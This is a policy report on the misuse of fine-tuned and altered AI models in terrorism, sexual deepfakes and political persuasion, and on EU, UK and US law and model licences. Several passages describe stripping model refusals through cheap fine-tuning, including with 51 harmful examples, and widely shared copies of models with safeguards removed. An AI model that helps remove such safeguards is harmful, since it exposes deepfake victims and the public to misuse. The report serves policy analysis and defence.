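Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which an AI system helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths, though these might still have happened without AI. Its summary does not separate altered models from ordinary ones. Police in Las Vegas said that the man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, an ordinary chatbot, about explosives.

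Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise the habit of portraying violent extremists as quick and skilled at adopting new technology. If they are right, few terrorists will fine-tune a model themselves, but terrorists could still download a copy that someone else has altered. Tech Against Terrorism therefore asks governments to track how altered models spread, and does not call for a ban on open models.

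No publicly documented cyberattack or terrorist plot seems to have depended on the attacker's own ability to fine-tune a model. The evidence is thin, because investigators rarely publish which model an attacker used or whether anyone had altered it. Data on how often attackers turned to an altered model after an ordinary one refused would be especially useful, because refusals that could not be removed might have stopped those attackers.

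## What do they achieve against sexual deepfakes and political manipulation?

Hackers and terrorists seem to have had little need to fine-tune models, but people who make sexual deepfakes do it on a large scale. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that appears to show a real person. A public image model may be able to produce convincing pictures of people but not of a particular woman, and fine-tuning can add her likeness.

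When fine-tuning removes a chatbot's refusals, the harm depends on what the model had already learned and on how people use its answers. An image-model add-on that depicts one woman without her consent is much closer to being the harmful product itself. Once one person has made it, anyone who downloads it can produce unlimited pictures of her without training anything. The file is small and works with an image model that is already public, so the checks on a company's hosted fine-tuning service don't apply to it.

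### Nearly 15 million downloads

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted these models on Civitai, the image-model site, from its launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They searched for the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders used almost exclusively for models that make realistic pictures of identifiable people. For ethical reasons, they didn't generate any pictures.

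| What they counted on Civitai | Number |
|---|---|
| Models tagged "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
| Total downloads of these models | 14,908,183 |
| Models tagged as LoRA add-ons | 27,549 (80%) |
| Models tagged "sexy" | 4,998 (14.5%) |
| Models tagged "Instagram" or "Insta" | 1,165 (3.4%) |
| Users who had uploaded at least one | 2,804 |

That is an average of 433 downloads per model. Of the 100 most popular models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man, and two depicted mixed groups. In a separate sample of 2,083 deepfake models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

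It is unclear how many of the models people used to make sexual images. Civitai's rules discouraged uploaders from advertising that purpose, so the tags probably understate how common it was. But some people may have downloaded a model of an actor for a harmless joke. The count also misses anything people shared privately.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model that is cheap to adapt. By December, users were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month.

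A small group of people made most of these models. About half of the uploaders had shared only one model, while the other half accounted for 96% of the total, and a single user had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest banning prolific uploaders as well as deleting their models. Deleting the most popular files would also have some effect, since the top 100 accounted for almost a tenth of all downloads.

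These measures would do less for people who aren't famous. One of the models depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. If a man wants sexual images of a colleague, there is probably no ready-made add-on to take down. He might make one himself and never share it. Hawkins and colleagues found that making one takes little time, data or expertise.

### When sharing sites ban the models

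At the end of 2024, the two main sites had different rules. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted. Civitai prohibited "mature or suggestive" portrayals of real people, but in practice the rule covered only the pictures that advertised a model, not what the model could produce. Among the popular image models that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, 18% of those on Civitai and 4% of those on Hugging Face were deepfake models. Hugging Face's stricter rule may have contributed to the difference, but Civitai may also have attracted more people who wanted to make deepfakes because it specialises in image models. Hugging Face still hosted almost 200 deepfake models despite its rule.

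Civitai's strict ban on realistic depictions of minors is better evidence that a ban can work. The researchers found no models designed to make such depictions. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. It was hosting tens of thousands of models of adults at the same time, so the difference probably came from a clearer rule and more effort to enforce it. The people it turned away may have gone elsewhere, though.

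Many users went elsewhere after Civitai banned models of real people in 2025. 404 Media later found about 5,000 such models on Hugging Face. If all of them came from Civitai, they were roughly one in seven of the celebrity models that Civitai hosted at the end of 2024. Others may have survived on smaller sites or private computers, so this fraction is only a rough guide to how much the ban reduced public access, and it doesn't show whether people made fewer sexual images.

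Cutting off payments would probably not discourage people who upload deepfake models much. By the end of 2024, these models had earned about $1,500 in tips on Civitai, or about four cents per model. A site that depends on card payments to stay open has much more to lose, so pressuring the site could achieve more than pressuring its users.

Bans on add-ons also prevent less when ordinary image tools can do the same thing, because someone who can use such a tool doesn't need an add-on for depicting a particular woman. In July 2026, a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

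Investigators can also act against the sites that host the images. Researchers at Lancaster University and Dartmouth College checked 400 web addresses in early 2026 and found 88 sites that hosted AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, including 38 dedicated to such images. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), the sites relied on well-known companies for hosting, security certificates, advertising and email. Any of these companies could make a site harder to run. Bradbury's *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (2026) reports that in September, Manhattan prosecutors took down 12 sites with videos depicting some 1,200 people, the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfakes. Closing a few sites can therefore reduce access to images of many victims, at least until somebody uploads the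 videos again.

### The UK's offence for models made to produce abuse images

UK law prohibits making, possessing or sharing sexual abuse images of children, including AI-generated ones. But in a May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government acknowledged that the fine-tuned models used to make these images were "not currently illegal". Offenders were adapting ordinary image models and selling the adapted versions to one another. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, found one web page linking to models for generating images of 128 named victims of abuse.

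The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for creating these images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence should cover both a downloadable add-on and a website that runs one for customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. There are defences for people who received the model unasked and didn't keep it for long, and for those who had no reason to suspect what it was.

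The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do. According to the factsheet, it will not criminalise developers of general AI models that other people misuse. A model's purpose should be easier to establish than a hacking tool's, because a model adapted to produce child abuse images has no comparable legitimate market.

A website that stores a user's file doesn't commit the offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. This gives hosting sites a strong reason to act on complaints, but the offence doesn't require them to search for unreported models.

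Laws against this material can also make safeguards harder to test, since a developer who checks whether a model will produce abuse images might create one. The UK government's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a measure that would allow such testing. According to the factsheet, ministers will also be able to permit suitable organisations to possess the prohibited models for this purpose.

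It is too early to judge the new offence. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, and *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Tang, 2026) gives June 29 as the date it would take effect. But this offence did not start then, because a minister must appoint its start date. It was still marked as not in force in the official text in late August. Until it starts, police can't charge anyone with it, though they can use existing laws against the images. Meanwhile, IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

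The law on fake sexual images of adults has moved faster in one respect, because creating one without consent, or asking someone else to, has been a crime since February 6, 2026, under the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). This applies whether the person used a fine-tuned model or an ordinary one. The 2026 Act also makes it an offence to make or supply tools that generate such images, and the Home Office issued guidance to police on these offences in October.

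Enforcing these laws has been difficult even when the images came from a hosted service. Police have investigated sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Several cases stalled because officers couldn't identify suspects, get information from the social network X or pursue people abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Sharing an image leaves traces, but to get them police need cooperation from the companies that hold them.

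### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Political manipulation is much harder to identify, because a persuasive message may be true, polite and legal. Some fear that fine-tuning could make a cheap chatbot unusually effective at producing propaganda.

The largest test of this is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in conversations about politics with one of 19 language models. The models argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated

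effect = average rating after a persuasive conversation − average rating without one

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways of making models more persuasive. Their main form of fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning, trained a model to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds. They also used reward modelling, in which a separate model learns to predict which replies will persuade people and chooses from the chatbot's possible answers.

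| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of open-weight models | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Reward modelling with open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Reward modelling with commercial closed models | 0.63 |
| Asking for facts and evidence, compared with a simple request to persuade | 2.29 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.43 |

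The first row lets us compare reward modelling with model size. The researchers' estimate implies

extra persuasion = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power / old computing power)

By this formula, matching the 2.32 points from reward modelling would take about 29 times as much computing power. The true figure could be from about 12 to 150 times, given the uncertainty in the 1.59.

Developers' own training also has a large effect on how persuasive a model is. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is a bigger gain than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Restrictions on customers' fine-tuning would not affect such gains, so a developer worried about persuasion would also have to measure it after its own training.

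Models seemed to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is a reason to worry about persuasive chatbots even if they never threaten or insult anyone.

The experiment may overstate what a political campaign could achieve. Its participants were paid to take part, whereas most people can ignore a political chatbot. Moving someone a few points on a rating scale is also much less than changing their vote. However, the newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones may be more persuasive.

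### Would it help to restrict only the largest models?

Results for a small model suggest that governments would miss a lot of AI persuasion if they concentrated on the few companies that train the largest models. Llama-3.1-8B, which people can download and run on a good laptop, moved opinions by about 6 points without any training for persuasion. Reward modelling raised this to about 9 points, matching or exceeding the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much computing power to pretrain.

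However, a large model selected the small model's replies. Hackenburg and colleagues built it by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations. The complete system was therefore much larger than an 8-billion-weight model, and a restriction on fine-tuning GPT-4o could have stopped the researchers from building it this way. Such a restriction probably offers little lasting protection, since people can now download models more capable than GPT-4o and may be able to use one of those instead. For a small group, collecting tens of thousands of conversations with real people and recording how each one changed their opinions may be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

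Even a restriction that stopped all persuasion training would leave most of the models' persuasive effect in place. The small model had about two-thirds of its final effect before reward modelling. Commercial models were already persuasive when users asked them to be, and reward modelling added little. Supervised fine-tuning, the kind customers can most easily do through a hosted service, made no clear difference.

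Extending the restriction to small models would also affect many projects unrelated to politics, and it would be hard to enforce on a laptop. About half of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues expected fine-tuning restrictions to reduce harm to democratic processes. The persuasion experiments give that expectation little support, but they covered only one kind of harm. Fake recordings of candidates, for example, have more in common with sexual deepfakes because they use a real person's likeness.

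### Recognising the harm

A company that screens training data must recognise what it is trying to stop. This is relatively straightforward for child abuse images, because they are illegal whatever their purpose. Pictures of adults are harder to screen, because a file doesn't show whether the person consented. But an add-on offered publicly under an actor's name is easy to find, and a hosting site can ask the uploader for proof of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

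Persuasive training data can look like any other political conversation. Filters for hate or violence would probably not flag a courteous argument about taxes. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models for propaganda, but advocacy is hard to distinguish from propaganda. A charity that wants people to get vaccinated and a group that wants them to distrust elections might both train a model to be persuasive. Fact-checking would catch some of the worst examples, but it takes a lot of work. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. Even then, a model trained only on accurate arguments could still make false ones when a user asked.

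Much of the demand for sexual deepfakes comes from casual users who download files others have made, so removing those files from popular sites can prevent some harm even if determined people still get them. Large-scale political manipulation is more likely to come from organised groups with money and a reason to persist. They can use an ordinary model, or train one on their own computers, where no company screens the data.

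## How do laws and licences treat people who fine-tune?

Governments can't watch what people train on their own computers, but they can hold them responsible for the result. The main laws that affect fine-tuning work this way. Whether the threat changes anyone's behaviour depends partly on simple arithmetic:

expected penalty = chance of facing the penalty × size of the penalty

Legal penalties are more likely to deter people who can be identified and have something to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employer could save $20,000 by not testing its fine-tuned hiring model for bias. If skipping the test brings a 10% chance of losing $500,000 in court, the expected penalty is $50,000, so the test is worth paying for. The employer has an address, records and money to lose. If someone who shares an altered model under a false name has a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing the same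 penalty, their expected penalty is only $500. Penalties are unlikely to deter a person who wants to start an epidemic and doesn't expect to survive it.

Legal responsibility also leaves businesses free to choose a remedy, including retraining the model, which a ban on fine-tuning would rule out. But a legal duty does little for people who don't know they have a problem, such as a clinic that has unknowingly weakened its model's refusals.

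### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on "providers", who develop an AI model or system and put it on the market. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act treats the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform.

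The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines. It considers modifiers to be providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it suggests a rough test:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

People who modify a model beyond this threshold usually have to document only their own changes and data. If the original model has systemic risk, they also take on the safety duties and must notify the Commission.

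To see how high the threshold is, take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Full fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so the threshold amounts to a third of the tokens used in the original training. The table compares this threshold with two fine-tuning jobs. One is the clinic's, assuming 5,000 consultations of 2,000 tokens each and three passes through the data. The other uses 51 harmful examples, assuming 500 tokens each and ten passes. Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards from Llama models with that number of examples.

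| Training | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Threshold for a provider's duties | 5.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| The clinic's consultations | 30 million | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0002% |
| 51 harmful examples | 255,000 | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000002% |

An adversary could remove the model's refusals about 20 million times before using enough compute to cross the threshold. Removing them with LoRA would take somewhat less.

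The guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers who don't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it. The fallback is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would be about a quarter of the usual threshold, but still more than 5 million times the computing for the 51 examples.

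The threshold is also a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has restored missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model needed at most 0.4% as many tokens as it was pretrained on to recover its missing abilities. However, the Act might not count such a specialised model as general-purpose.

The Commission set the threshold high on purpose. It accepts that few modifications meet it now, and expects more to do so as people use more computing to modify models. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models and shouldn't be unduly burdened for making small changes. That is reasonable for the clinic, which would gain little from writing a copyright policy. But because the test measures the computing used to make a change, it doesn't catch the removal of refusals, which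 takes almost no computing.

In principle, the Commission could still argue that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. It calls the threshold only indicative, and its *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the same FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. The Act also defines placing a model on the market as a commercial activity, even when the model is free, so a hobbyist who uploads an altered model may not be covered.

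Responsibility for modifications that take little compute therefore seems to stay mostly with the original developer. Above the threshold, the Commission shifts duties to whoever fine-tunes the model, on the grounds that the developer can't reasonably foresee how such heavy retraining will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of lighter retraining, including the loss of refusals. That would call for tests like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

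In hosted fine-tuning, the host may count as the modifier instead of the customer. The Commission decides case by case and considers control of the weights an important factor. If the host is responsible, the duty falls on the company best able to test the finished model.

### When the use matters more than the training

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring and lending. These rules apply regardless of the amount of computing used. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a company can take on a provider's duties by putting its name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

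An employer that adapts a general chatbot to shortlist applicants would probably fall under the last of these, even if it only wrote new instructions. It would then have to look for bias in any data it trained the model on and try to correct that bias. The clinic's note-taking model probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if the clinic retrained it to decide which emergency patients to see first. This approach suits bias much better than a compute threshold does, because biased decisions cause the harm and the people making them are usually easy to find.

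It is less clear how much fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification of an already high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes some of these duties easier to carry out. When a company becomes the new provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must supply technical documents, warn of known failures and give access for testing, and can be fined if it doesn't. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and many may say so.

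The amendment also lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This removes an obstacle, because an employer can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which. Outside high-risk systems, though, the amendment allows this work but doesn't require it.

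Several of the rules do not apply yet:

| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market by August 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | December 2, 2027 |
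| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its rules for them take effect, until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption could discourage useful fine-tuning. A company that discovers in 2028 that its old hiring model is unfair might put off retraining it if that would bring the whole system under the Act.

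The EU bans AI systems whose purpose is to produce sexual deepfakes. It also bans systems that can easily produce them "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack adequate safeguards. The developer of an ordinary image model therefore shouldn't be liable merely because a stranger could fine-tune it to undress people, but a company that sells a version adapted for that purpose would be. The UK's offence for models that produce child abuse images makes a similar distinction. It is unclear whether the EU ban, which covers AI systems, would apply to an add-on file shared without any software.

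### American policy on where models come from

In its 2024 report on open models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA advised against immediate limits on publishing weights because it thought there was too little evidence of danger to justify them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required developers of advanced models to report some information, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Six months later, Özcan and colleagues found voluntary federal guidelines but no enforceable rules specifically on developing or deploying open-weight models.

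The federal government has since turned its attention to where models come from. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

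In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs warn that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also estimate that stripping the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

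*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a record of what a product contains. This record could help a buyer find out that a product relies on a fine-tuned copy of a model with known problems.

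These recommendations are not law. If Congress adopted them, a contractor that fine-tuned a Chinese model and tested it carefully could not use it on federal work, while someone who removed the refusals from an American model would be unaffected. That may make sense if the concern is espionage or dependence on China. It would do little to prevent the misuse that fine-tuning restrictions are meant to stop, since criminals would not be using the models for federal work.

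### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, then repealed it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the governor signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law covers only automated technology used in consequential decisions about people, and it drops the earlier act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the requirement to run a risk management programme, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

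The new act relies more on explanations. If a tool materially influences an employer's decision to reject someone, the employer must describe the tool's role within 30 days, CFO Dive reports. In the earlier hiring example, a rejected woman would learn that a model had helped to assess her, but not that it shortlisted qualified men more often than qualified women. The 2024 act gave employers more reason to check for such a gap.

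Employers can still face discrimination claims. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and the companies using their systems can't shift responsibility for these claims by contract. A contract clause therefore can't protect an employer that makes a fair model biased by training it on biased records, or a developer whose model was biased from the start.

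### What licences forbid

Model licences can bind people whom these laws don't cover, at least in principle. Meta's licence for Llama allows fine-tuning but forbids many uses of the result, including weapons development and discrimination in hiring or lending. Since Llama 3.2, it has also forbidden intentionally removing the model's safety measures. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and require them to delete the model.

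Responsible-AI licences are meant to keep such limits on a model as people adapt it. BigScience, an international research project, wrote one in 2022 for its language model BLOOM. Anyone who shares a fine-tuned version must impose the same limits on the people who receive it. The forbidden uses include giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. These terms might deter a careful clinic from using the model even for useful work, but a fraudster would ignore them.

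Developers can include safety terms like these and still qualify for the AI Act's lighter treatment of open-source models. The Commission accepts such terms if they are proportionate and aimed at significant risks. It doesn't accept commercial limits, such as the Llama licence's requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get separate permission. Models with systemic risk get no exemption from the Act's documentation duties, whatever their licence.

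To enforce any of these terms, a developer has to learn about a breach, identify the person responsible and bring a claim in a country whose courts will help. Özcan and colleagues concluded from the alleged Chinese military use of Llama that access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions on them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, counts hundreds of copies of gpt-oss without safeguards. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people modify the model freely, so making those copies did not in itself breach the licence.

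Licences are easier to enforce against large companies. A business with millions of customers can't easily hide which model it uses, and it has far more to lose from a lawsuit than an anonymous uploader. According to the House report, new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.
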